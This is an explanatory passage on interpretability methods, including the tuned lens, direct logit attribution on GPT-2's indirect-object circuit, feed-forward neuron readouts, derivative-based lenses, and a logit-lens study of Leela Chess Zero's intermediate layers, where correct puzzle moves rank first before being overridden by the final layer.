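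The tuned lens's gains don't extend to every kind of input. *LatentLens* (2026) tested it on language models that also process images, and counted how often the readout at an image position was interpretable. The tuned lens improved on the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points in one combination of language model and image encoder and did worse in the other three. One possible reason is that the translators had only about 1.15 million image tokens to learn from. Another is that they learn to match the model's next-word prediction, which in the middle of an image may have little to do with what the image shows.

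### Using a translator somewhere else

If the basis changes gradually from layer to layer, a translator trained on one layer should work nearly as well on its neighbours. Belrose and colleagues tested this on Pythia 12B by applying each layer's translator to every other layer and measuring the increase in loss. The increase was small for nearby layers and generally larger when the two layers' covariance matrices were less similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between loss increase and covariance similarity.

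The transfer results are better evidence of drift than the covariance results alone because they measure whether the same map still produces the right words. They also show the effect of the outliers, since translators trained on layers with the outlier coordinates did worse on layers without them than the other way round.

Translators trained on a model also work on fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna 13B is a chat model made by further training LLaMA 13B. Belrose and colleagues combined LLaMA's translators with Vicuna's own output matrix and compared the result with a lens trained on Vicuna. On a set of conversations, there was no significant difference. On general text, the copied lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than the lens trained on Vicuna. That gap is not negligible, as it comes to 1.2 bits for a four-byte token, but the copied lens still did far better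 than the logit lens. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights and seems to leave the model's basis mostly unchanged, whereas separately trained copies of a model can differ by what looks like a random rotation.

### Whether the lens and the network use the same directions

A trained readout can rely on information that the network itself never uses. Belrose and colleagues tested for this with a procedure called causal basis extraction. It starts with the direction in the stream that matters most to the tuned lens. To measure how much a direction matters, the procedure replaces each state's component along it with the average over the dataset, and records how far the lens's output moves:

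influence of v = average KL(output before || output after erasing v).

After finding the most influential direction, the method searches for the next most influential one at right angles to it, and so on. Belrose and colleagues then erased the same directions from the network's states as it ran and measured the change in its final output.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the network was 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the network. The network was somewhat more sensitive than the lens overall, and every direction changed the network's output by at least 0.002 bits.

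Belrose and colleagues also tested whether changing a hidden state shifts the lens's output and the network's output in the same way, since the two can change by similar amounts but toward different tokens. In Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced a state's components along them with those from another text. They then compared how the log probabilities changed in the lens and in the network, giving more weight to likely tokens. The changes agreed better in later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

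### Reading a state or guessing the answer

The main objection to the tuned lens is that its training rewards predicting the final output, regardless of how the lens does it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes what the model is likely to predict from what it is computing, and warns that the lens's translators may hide intermediate steps.

At some early layer, the last position of the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" may encode only that the text is about the Eiffel Tower. A translator could learn that such states usually lead to the output "Paris" and return "Paris" before any layer has retrieved the city. The offset can have a similar effect without using the state at all. In the three-word network, it changed the readout from "dog" to "cat" by adding what the last layer had yet to add.

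Trained probes can pick up spurious cues. Belrose and colleagues address this with a training target that doesn't reward the lens for outperforming the network, and with causal experiments. The experiments are good evidence that the lens doesn't rely on cues the network ignores, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't rely on cues the network uses only in later layers. In the Eiffel Tower example, erasing "Eiffel" would change both the lens's output and the network's, so the lens would pass the test even though it had skipped a step. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that the tuned lens does skip steps in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that its early advantage in that model comes from the offset alone.

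The same worry applies to the common words that dominate the tuned lens's early readouts, which Gupta and colleagues interpret as the network's first guesses. In one of several checks, they averaged the predictions over many texts. The tuned lens gave each token about the same probability at early layers as the final layer did, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little. So the tuned lens doesn't inflate common words on average. But training should produce this match even if the early states contain almost no information, so the result can't show that the guesses come from the states.

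They also retrained the translators for Pythia 6.9B with "the" weighted 1,000 times less in the training loss. "The" was still the second most common top guess in early layers, so the preference probably does not come simply from how often the word appeared in training, though this test covers only one word.

All the translators have the same objective, but its effect should vary by layer. The less information a state contains about the next word, the more the objective rewards predictions close to the average, so a fault in the method should favour common words most strongly in early layers. The shared objective therefore doesn't support Gupta and colleagues' further claim that such a fault should favour common words at every layer.

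On multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens shows the permitted answers, A to D, rising to the top of a network's ranking before the network chooses between them. Gupta and colleagues' more convincing evidence comes from an experiment that doesn't involve the lens. They copied states from a sentiment task, whose permitted answers were "positive" and "negative", into runs on multiple-choice questions. The network still answered with a letter when the state was copied at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was copied at a late layer.

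In three of the four models tested, the tuned lens placed this transition at about the right layer. In Llama 3 8B it placed it too late, partly because words that weren't permitted answers, such as "neutral", stayed high in the ranking. The tuned lens can therefore track real changes in what a network is ready to output, even if it doesn't reliably show the steps that led to them.

### One matrix for input and output

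None of this explains why the logit lens works on GPT-2 but not on GPT-Neo. One possible explanation is that GPT-Neo ties its weights, meaning it uses a single matrix for both embedding and unembedding. EleutherAI's later Pythia models are a natural comparison because they build on the same architecture and use the same training text, but have separate matrices.

Lopardo and colleagues found that GPT-Neo 2.7B's shared matrix, like OLMo-1B's, ends up closer to an output matrix than to an input matrix. After they fitted a linear map, the matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.64 with Pythia 2.8B's output matrix and 0.51 with Pythia's input matrix. They also trained tuned lenses on three pairs of models and measured how far the readout at the input remained from the final output.

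| Tied model | Untied model | Distance, tied | Distance, untied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | OLMo-1B-0724 | 9.2 bits | 7.0 bits |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Pythia 2.8B | about 17 bits | about 7 bits |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | about 25 bits | about 12 bits |

In every pair, the early layers of the tied model were harder to translate, but the figures for GPT-Neo and Qwen3-4B are suspiciously high. A readout that gave all 50,257 of GPT-Neo's tokens equal probability would be at most 15.6 bits from the final output, so a trained readout at 17 bits is worse than an even guess. Qwen3-4B's readout is also worse than an even guess, which would be at most 17.2 bits off for its vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. Training probably did not find good translators for these two models. The gap may still reflect a real difference between tied and untied models, but it partly reflects how hard the translators are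 to train, and the OLMo pair is the more trustworthy comparison.

Over the first 1,000 training steps of a tied OLMo-1B, about 70% of the gradient signal reaching the shared matrix came from its use at the output. To test whether this imbalance shapes the matrix, Lopardo and colleagues trained another copy with the input-side gradients multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, the rebalanced copy's matrix was more similar to an untied input matrix than the original's was (0.222 versus 0.216) and less similar to an untied output matrix (0.369 versus 0.384). Both differences are in the predicted direction, but they are small, and each setting had only one training run. Neither copy did consistently better on standard language benchmarks. The researchers reported no tuned-lens results for the rebalanced copy, so the experiment leaves open whether changing the balance would make the layers easier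 to read.

The main problem with weight tying as an explanation is that GPT-2 also ties its weights, and the logit lens works on it. The depths don't match well either. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the gap from Pythia mostly closed by around layer 10, but the extended logit lens remained unreadable until layer 21. Tying might make the early layers worse, but something else must explain the failure in the ten or so layers after that.

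Representational drift is a better candidate explanation for those layers, but its role in GPT-Neo is still inferred, because the covariance and transfer measurements come from Pythia 12B. A translator could succeed on GPT-Neo by correcting a drifting basis, a missing offset or a few outlier coordinates. Fitting only an offset, and then only a rotation, to GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT would help separate these explanations. These tests would not explain why training produced intermediate layers that are readable through the logit lens in GPT-2 but not in GPT-Neo, which was built to resemble GPT-3.

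## GPT-2 small: tracing which components write a name

A lens readout covers everything in the residual stream at one depth, so it can show that a word has become likely but not which part of the network made it likely. Because the stream is a running total, the output matrix can also score what each part of the network adds, a method called direct logit attribution. The best-known work on this question studies how GPT-2 small, the 12-layer version of the model, chooses the correct one of two names to finish a sentence.

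### Splitting a logit into parts

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, set out the derivation. Let e be the input embedding, and let a_j and m_j be the vectors that the attention and feed-forward parts of layer j add. The final state is

h_L = e + Σ_j (a_j + m_j).

Leaving normalization aside, the logit of a token w is the dot product of h_L with u_w, the token's row of W_U. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

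logit_w = u_w · e + Σ_j (u_w · a_j + u_w · m_j).

Each a_j splits into one vector per head, and each head's vector splits into one part for every position the head attends to. Ferrando and colleagues also estimate how much each input word contributes to the vector at each position. After the opening "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small gives *has* a logit 3.1 higher than *have*, and they trace this difference to "report", the noun the verb must agree with.

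The final normalization complicates the sum because it divides the state by a number s that depends on all the writes together. Researchers usually record s during an ordinary run and treat it as a constant, so a write c contributes u_w · c / s. To compare two answers, they subtract the contributions for one from those for the other.

The three-word network from the first section ended in the state (1.6, 0.7), which is the sum of three writes:

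| Write | cat | dog | cat minus dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.6) | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| (0.9, −0.1) | 0.9 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| Sum: (1.6, 0.7) | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The logit lens gives the running totals of the last column, which are −0.5, −0.1 and 0.9. The top word changes only at the last write, although the second write also favoured "cat".

With RMSNorm added, s is 1.23, and the last write contributes 0.81 to a total difference of 0.73. Subtracting that contribution predicts a difference of −0.08 if the write is deleted. The real difference is −0.13, because deleting the write also shrinks the state, which lowers s to 0.75. Direct logit attribution is therefore exact for the run that took place, but it only approximates the effect of removing a component, even when the removal can't change any later layer's output.

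### From a repeated name to an answer

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tests GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Over 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56 logits, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name.

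The model must detect that "John" occurs twice, and it does so at the second "John". *Duplicate token heads* there attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is a repeat. *Previous token heads* copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went", and *induction heads* at the second "John" attend to that word. Induction heads usually help a model continue a repeated sequence, but here their output also signals that the name is a repeat.

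The signal then has to reach the final "to", where the model makes its prediction. Four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) attend from "to" mainly to the second "John" and copy the signal across. Each head in the next group has a query, a vector whose comparison with each position determines how much attention that position gets. The copied signal changes these queries so that the heads attend less to "John".

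These are the three *name mover heads*, in the tenth and eleventh layers. They give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average and copy the name to the last position, where W_U converts it into a high score. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the state of a name early in the network and passed it through a head's weights, as if the head attended to nothing else. They then applied the final normalization and W_U, which is in effect a logit lens on the output of a single head. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

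The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on *where* the first "John" is. Wang and colleagues showed this by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, in which the position, the name or both were different. The resulting logit difference was approximately

2.31 P + 0.99 T.

P is 1 if the signal points to the original position and −1 if it points to Mary's position. T is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for "Mary". With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30. The measured difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". A position has no obvious counterpart in the vocabulary, so a list of top tokens would probably be a poor way to discover this signal.

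### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names. In the original run, they replaced one head's output with its value from the second run, but only along chosen routes, and kept the other heads fixed. If the logit difference fell sharply, those routes mattered. Their "direct effect" on the output includes routes through feed-forward layers, so it is broader than direct logit attribution, which counts only the skip connections.

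The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced all other heads' outputs with averages from sentences with unrelated names, the circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference. They left every feed-forward layer in place, so this figure covers only attention. The model could still do the task when any one feed-forward layer after the first was removed, but not when all of them were.

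Two of the 26 heads make the right answer less likely. These *negative name mover heads* attend to names much as the name movers do, but they lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging protects the model from very large losses when it is wrong.

Surprisingly, removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Eight *backup name mover heads*, which had contributed little before, now wrote much of the answer. The negative heads also opposed the answer less, and one began to support it.

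The circuit failed the hardest test, which checks whether it is complete. If it were, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model would have a similar effect. The effects were similar for random sets of heads, but a search for bad cases found sets where the results differed by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original logit difference. The 26 heads can do most of the task, but other heads can evidently do much of it too.

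Wang and colleagues used their account of the circuit to find inputs that would confuse the model. When an extra sentence repeated "Mary", GPT-2 small gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John". They concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

### Why other heads make up the loss

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. Work from 2026 describes in more detail what happens after a deletion, but it doesn't settle how training produces this behavior.

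Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, deleted heads that copy the right name in the largest GPT-2 and used direct logit attribution to measure what compensated for the loss. After they removed ten heads, the output was 0.97 logits better than expected from the loss of those heads' contributions alone. Changes in the remaining heads and feed-forward layers accounted for 0.51 logits. Another 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress whichever name the model is about to predict; these had less to suppress because the name was predicted less strongly. The rest came from normalization.

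Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no component switches on in an emergency. Instead of only deleting a signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (intact) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and fitted each later component's contribution with a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

In the name circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted this rule, all with a negative γ. Their contribution therefore rises steadily as the signal weakens, even before anything is removed. For those seven heads, this is good evidence against a backup system that activates only after a failure. A single deletion measures only one point on the line, so it can't distinguish a steady response from a sudden one.

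The logit lens also shows suppression. In Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues found that the right name's average lead rose above its final value at intermediate layers and then fell. In the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, the lead was highest at the output. This fits the strength of the suppressing heads, which removed 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest. The size of the intermediate peak depends on how the states are normalized, so the comparison between models is more informative than any single value.

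### What feed-forward layers add

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) split feed-forward layers in a similar way, neuron by neuron. A neuron with output vector v_i and activation m_i changes the logit of token w by m_i (u_w · v_i), again ignoring normalization. The factor u_w · v_i doesn't depend on the input, so we can use W_U to rank the whole vocabulary for each neuron without running the model.

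Geva and colleagues sampled ten output vectors per layer from GPT-2 small and from WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least four of each vector's top 30 tokens. One GPT-2 vector promoted *drinks*, *coffee*, *tea* and *soda*, along with *burgers* and *sushi*.

| Share of top tokens that fit a concept | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons' output vectors | 36.7% | 55.1% |
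| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole layers' outputs | 11.8% | 19.7% |

The figures for neurons and whole layers exclude patterns of very common words and punctuation. People can find patterns even in random lists, so the second row is the relevant baseline. The results are well above it, but most of the top tokens in GPT-2 still fit no concept the students could name. Whole layers did worse than single neurons, presumably because adding many word lists together blurs them.

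Geva and colleagues also concluded that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting tokens. In a 24-layer GPT-2, when the eventual answer took first place for good, the ten strongest neurons in that layer raised its logit by an average of 1.3, and the strongest of them raised it by 8.5. When a leading token lost first place, the ten strongest neurons still raised its logit by an average of 0.1, so other tokens seem to have been promoted past it. But adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an increase of 0.1 means little without the changes in the other tokens' logits. Some neurons in the last few layers also strongly lowered the leading token's logit.

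They tested the readouts by choosing ten neurons that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixing their activations at 3. On prompts designed to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. The word lists therefore give some information about what the neurons do, although holding a neuron at a high activation is quite different from its normal behaviour.

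### Writes that later layers erase

Both kinds of attribution give a write full credit even if a later layer cancels it. Suppose the three-word network also wrote (2, 0) at the start and (−2, 0) just before the end. The final scores would stay the same, but attribution would credit the (2, 0) write with 2 logits for "cat". The logit lens would also rank "cat" first at every depth between the two writes.

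Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a real case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model made for interpretability research. To follow a head's output b through the network, they measured how much of it remained in a later state x:

x · b / ‖b‖².

The value is 1 if x contains all of b and 0 if x has no component in b's direction. For one first-layer head, the value stayed close to 1 until the third layer's attention, where it fell to 0.12. Six of the third layer's eight heads wrote in the direction opposite to the first-layer head's output and together removed about 91% of it.

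To check that these heads were responding to the earlier write, Janiak and colleagues subtracted it from what the six heads copy. The value then stayed at 0.91. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had suggested that some components might clear the stream this way to free up room, because a network has far more neurons and heads than its stream has dimensions.

Direct logit attribution can credit the wrong head. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", GELU-4L correctly predicts "bottom", and the method gives a first-layer head much of the credit. When Janiak and colleagues replaced that head's input with unrelated text, its credit stayed about the same, so it could not have been using the words about the cupboard. Its output happens to align with the token direction for "bottom". Other highly ranked heads lost their apparent contribution in the same test.

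This is one head in a very small model. Attribution's arithmetic is still correct because the erasing heads receive matching negative scores, but it would be a mistake to interpret one term without the others. Janiak and colleagues recommend comparing prompts with different right answers and also using activation patching.

### Routes through later layers

A component can also affect the output without directly changing any answer's score. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small change where later heads attend, and Leela Zero's early information about ladders had essentially no direct effect on the move scores. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) reports another example, from calculus problems where a Gemma model wrote the wrong sign. Certain late heads had zero direct attribution, but removing them still changed the relative scores of the two signs because later feed-forward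 layers used their output.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks the effects that direct attribution misses for early heads, from least to most important, as normalization, later attention heads, and feed-forward layers. A learned linear lens could in principle correct for the first two, but it could not recover a word that appears only after a nonlinear function has acted on the head's output.

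Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, include these indirect routes by using derivatives. Let J_k be the matrix that describes how layer k's output responds to a small change in its input. If two layers remain, adding a small vector v to the stream changes the final state by approximately

(I + J_2)(I + J_1)v = v + J_1 v + J_2 v + J_2 J_1 v.

The first term travels along the skip connections and is the only one the logit lens includes. The next two each pass through one layer, and the last passes through both. Query Lens applies W_U to the whole sum.

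Lee and colleagues tested the method on directions from sparse autoencoders. They strengthened one direction at a time after neutral openings such as "Findings show that" and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most. They then counted how many of those tokens appeared in each lens's list.

| Model | Logit lens | Query Lens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 10.6% |
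| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3% | 9.4% |

The gain over the logit lens was larger for early layers, as one would expect if indirect routes matter more there. The tuned lens did no better than the logit lens in GPT-2 small, at 12.0%, perhaps because it was trained on whole states rather than single directions. But even Query Lens listed only about four of the 25 tokens in GPT-2 small. A derivative describes small changes, and strengthening a direction enough to steer a model may not be a small change.

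Query Lens was much more useful than the logit lens for finding which *inputs* activate a direction. Lee and colleagues traced derivatives back to the embedding and looked for the tokens whose substitution would activate the direction most. In GPT-2 small, the resulting lists covered 39% of the tokens that activated a direction most strongly in real sentences, compared with at most 12% for the logit lens.

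They also propose that each layer reads only a small subspace of the stream, which they call a channel. As evidence, they fitted low-rank matrices that predict a layer's response to a direction and found that matrices for the same receiving layer had similar column spaces. But a matrix's column space contains its outputs, so this is more direct evidence about where a layer writes than about what it reads.

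In *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to separate the routes even when the changes are large. A nonlinear layer's response to x_1 + x_2 is generally not the sum of its responses to x_1 and x_2, so their method approximates the response to the sum with a weighted average of two Taylor polynomials, one centred on each input. For example, a ReLU applied to 3 + (−1) outputs 2. The first-order polynomial centred on 3 gives 3 − 1 = 2 and the one centred on −1 gives 0, so the approximation is exact when all the weight is on the first.

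Repeating this through a 12-layer network gives 2^12, or 4,096, paths from input to output, plus a remainder. The remainder doesn't necessarily shrink with higher-order polynomials, so Chen and colleagues present the result as a way to rewrite the network, not as an approximation that keeps improving. They can evaluate short paths for every token without using any text. In Llama-2-7B, for example, they found two feed-forward layers that promote the ending "-ing".

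The logit lens is the simplest case of their scheme. If D stands for the final normalization and W_U together, the lens replaces D(h_L) with D(h_l). A first-order version adds a correction:

D(h_l) + D′(h_l)(h_L − h_l).

On GPT-Neo 2.7B, where the logit lens fails, Chen and colleagues found that higher-order versions gave more meaningful readouts. They suggest that the correction may capture indirect effects of early layers. But the correction uses h_L − h_l, the sum of everything the later layers add, so it depends on the final state. In the three-word network without normalization, the first-order readout is "cat" at every depth, even where the state favours "dog". Better readouts are therefore weak evidence that GPT-Neo's intermediate states already contained the predictions.

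## Leela Chess Zero: correct moves found and then overridden

The readouts so far relied on a residual stream that is a running total, or close to one. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, normalizes the total after every addition, so an early state would pass through many normalizations before reaching the output. Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek adapted the logit lens to this design in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They found thousands of positions in which the right move ranks first at an intermediate layer and then falls below another move.

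The engine's network is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and about 95 million parameters. It has one residual-stream vector for each of the 64 squares, whereas a language model has one for each token. Like Leela Zero, the engine combines its network with a search in real games, but most of the experiments use the network alone.

### A lens for a stream normalized after each addition

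Each layer makes two updates:

u = Norm(αh + attention(h))

h_next = Norm(αu + feedforward(u)).

Norm is LayerNorm with a learned bias added at the end. The constant α, about 2.34, gives the old state more weight relative to the new output.

To read the state after some layer, Sandmann and colleagues set the output of every later attention and feed-forward part to zero. They keep the later normalizations, but recompute the means and standard deviations for the state that now passes through them. They also set the biases of those normalizations to zero, because a bias is a fixed vector added by a later layer, and the lens leaves out such additions. They then pass the resulting vectors for all 64 squares through the network's own output head.

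With the later outputs removed, α has no effect, because the next normalization divides it out. The learned scales do affect the readout. In the three-word network, the middle state (0.7, 0.8) reads as "dog". If three later normalizations each multiply the first coordinate by 1.2 (ignoring the mean subtraction), it grows from 0.7 to 1.21 and the readout becomes "cat". A lens that skipped those normalizations would give the wrong word even if the later layers added nothing. A state read after layer 5 goes through 18 later normalizations.

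The output head is more complicated than W_U. It passes each square's vector through a small nonlinear network and produces two vectors, one for the square as the start of a move and one for the square as the destination. A move's logit is the dot product of its start square's start vector and its destination square's destination vector. The head then discards illegal moves and applies softmax, so even a meaningless readout would assign probability only to legal moves.

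### Playing strength at each layer

Sandmann and colleagues turned every readout into a player that chooses its top-ranked move, and ran a tournament in which each player played 6,400 games. They also ran the readouts as bots on the chess website Lichess, only against other bots.

| Readout | Tournament rating | Lichess blitz rating |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | 545 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 631 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 815 |
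| Layer 10 | 1,082 | 860 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 | 946 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 | 1,205 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 | 1,482 |
| Full network | 2,268 | 2,099 |

The tournament rating rises at every layer, which is good evidence that the readouts contain information about chess. But the gains are uneven. The layer 10 player is rated only 89 points above the layer 5 player, which gives it an expected score of about 62% in games between them. The last layer adds 598 points, more than layers 1 to 11 together.

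The rankings of moves change even later. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. On 10,000 positions from computer games, the correlation between each layer's ranking and the final one was negative in early layers and stayed low until about layer 12, when it rose sharply. The result was nearly the same when counting only moves that reached the top five at some layer, so the disagreement wasn't just noise among weak moves. The typical layer's probabilities were also about as concentrated as the final layer's, but on different moves.

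This conflicts with the idea that each layer refines the previous layer's guess until it reaches the answer. An earlier version of the paper applied the same measure to three sizes of GPT-2 and found that the correlation rose nearly linearly with depth. In the chess network, the readout can become stronger without becoming more similar to the final policy. Even in puzzles that the network solves, the leading move can change several times between layers. In one, the winning knight check led at layer 6 with 27% probability, a losing queen check at layer 9 with 49%, and a rook move at layer 12 with 52%. The knight check finished with 88%.

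Under iterative inference, the loss should fall from layer to layer, so the rising ratings fit it better than the rankings do. The low correlations could also come partly from a mismatch between the intermediate states and the output head, because the adapted lens corrects for the later normalizations but not for representational drift. A tuned lens would be a poor remedy because it is trained to match the final output, and Sandmann and colleagues were looking for disagreement with that output.

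### Information on the squares of later moves

Another possible reason for the plateau in the middle layers is that a move's logit depends only on the states at its starting and destination squares. Information stored on other squares affects the logit only after attention moves it to one of those two.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found information of this kind. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker network doesn't, then patched in activations from slightly altered boards. At layer 10, they patched the square where the third move lands, which is the player's own follow-up after the opponent's reply. This lowered the log odds of the correct *first* move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 unrelated squares averaged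 0.55.

One attention head in layer 12 often copies information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set that attention weight to zero, and in more than 10% of puzzles the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. They also trained a simple probe to predict the third move's destination from the network's states. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a randomly initialized network.

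The timing is consistent with the tournament results, in which ratings start to climb steeply at layer 12. But look-ahead probably doesn't explain the whole climb, because many positions in ordinary games don't require it.

How far the network looks ahead depends heavily on the position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh. The layer 12 head mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, as when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. In positions with two good continuations, corrupting the squares of one often led the network to choose the other. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the network considers moves in parallel.

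These experiments don't establish that the network runs a general search procedure. It may instead have learned many patterns that each span several moves, which would also make the third move's square important. For judging intermediate solutions, this distinction matters less than whether the network ranks the first move highest because of the moves that follow it.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct first move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They started with about 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those with a winning line of at least three moves. A weaker network had to give the first move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply one above 70%, which made the puzzle hard but the line forcing. The full network also had to give each of the player's later moves more than 50% once the earlier moves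 had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

In one example, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen, and every other move loses.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

The network ends up preferring a quiet queen move that leaves Black the equivalent of almost five pawns behind.

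Much of the forgetting happens in the network's last feed-forward part. Across all forgotten puzzles, the right move ranked first in 43.7% after layer 13 and in 63.4% after the attention part of layer 14. Only the feed-forward part of layer 14 remains, and after it the right move ranks first in none of these puzzles, by the definition of the set. The 63.4% does not follow from that definition, because the puzzles could have lost their solutions at any earlier layer.

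### Artefacts and lucky guesses

A puzzle can count as forgotten by chance, because the right move only has to appear in one of the intermediate readouts. A position typically has 30 to 40 legal moves. If 14 intermediate readouts each picked one of 35 moves at random, at least one would pick the right move in about a third of all puzzles. Among those puzzles, any given layer would rank the right move first only about 9% of the time, far below the 43.7% at layer 13. Random errors in the readout therefore can't explain most of the set.

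The treatment of biases doesn't explain why correct moves are overridden either. When Sandmann and colleagues kept the later normalization biases, the share of puzzles solved changed by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer, and the forgotten set stayed nearly the same. A mismatch near the end is still possible, because the last feed-forward part writes by far the largest vector in the network, and a readout taken just before it leaves out a great deal. However, on puzzles that the full network solves, the layer 13 readout already ranks the right move first 76.7% of the time, so the head can usually decode that state.

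A more serious possibility is that intermediate layers favor captures and checks in general, and so can rank the right move first without having solved the puzzle. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. In the checkmate example, four queen captures together had 98% of the probability at layer 0, and three of them lose. The readout's top move was right, but it looks more like the result of a general preference for captures than a solution. By layer 12, the probability of the losing captures had fallen to 6%, which suggests that the network had by then distinguished the winning capture from the others.

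Filtering with a weaker network doesn't remove all such guesses. The weaker network may reject a sacrifice because it shares the full network's bias against sacrifices, while an early layer picks the move for a superficial reason.

The look-ahead experiments are a better control. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching on the 5,597 suitable forgotten puzzles. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to a random square, and found it in 85.9% of the puzzles. A probe could also recover the third move. But the network might contain information about a continuation without that information causing it to rank the first move highest, so they also blocked the route by which the information travels.

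The test used the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first at layer 13. Setting the one look-ahead weight in the layer 12 head to zero removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, while setting all the head's other weights to zero did so in 9.8%. Also zeroing a similar weight in a layer 13 head raised the figure to 44.4%. Zeroing the strongest other weight in each of the two heads instead did so in 7.5% of the puzzles.

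This is strong evidence that many intermediate solutions depend on the continuation, which a lucky guess would not, but it doesn't cover all 8,648 puzzles. In more than half of those tested, the right move stayed on top after both cuts. Sandmann and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the information can take other routes, but some of the remaining puzzles may well be guesses. Their claim that the network "solved" these positions is therefore well supported for a substantial share of the set but unproven for the rest.

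The network's estimate of who is winning also gives less support to that claim. On forgotten puzzles, it gave the player an average winning chance of only 21.6%, which rose to 75.6% after the right move was played. If the network had worked out the win, its estimate before the move might have been higher. But the network computes this estimate from the last layer's output, so it can't show what earlier layers contained.

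### Steering against caution

To find out why the right moves lose their place, Sandmann and colleagues measured what kinds of positions each layer's favourite moves lead to. They used an older version of the chess engine Stockfish, which scores features such as king safety and threats separately. A layer's preference for a feature c is the average change in its score, weighted by the layer's move probabilities:

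preference = Σ_m p(m) (c after move m − c before).

From about layer 11 on, the readouts increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats over moves that create threats or expose the opponent's king.

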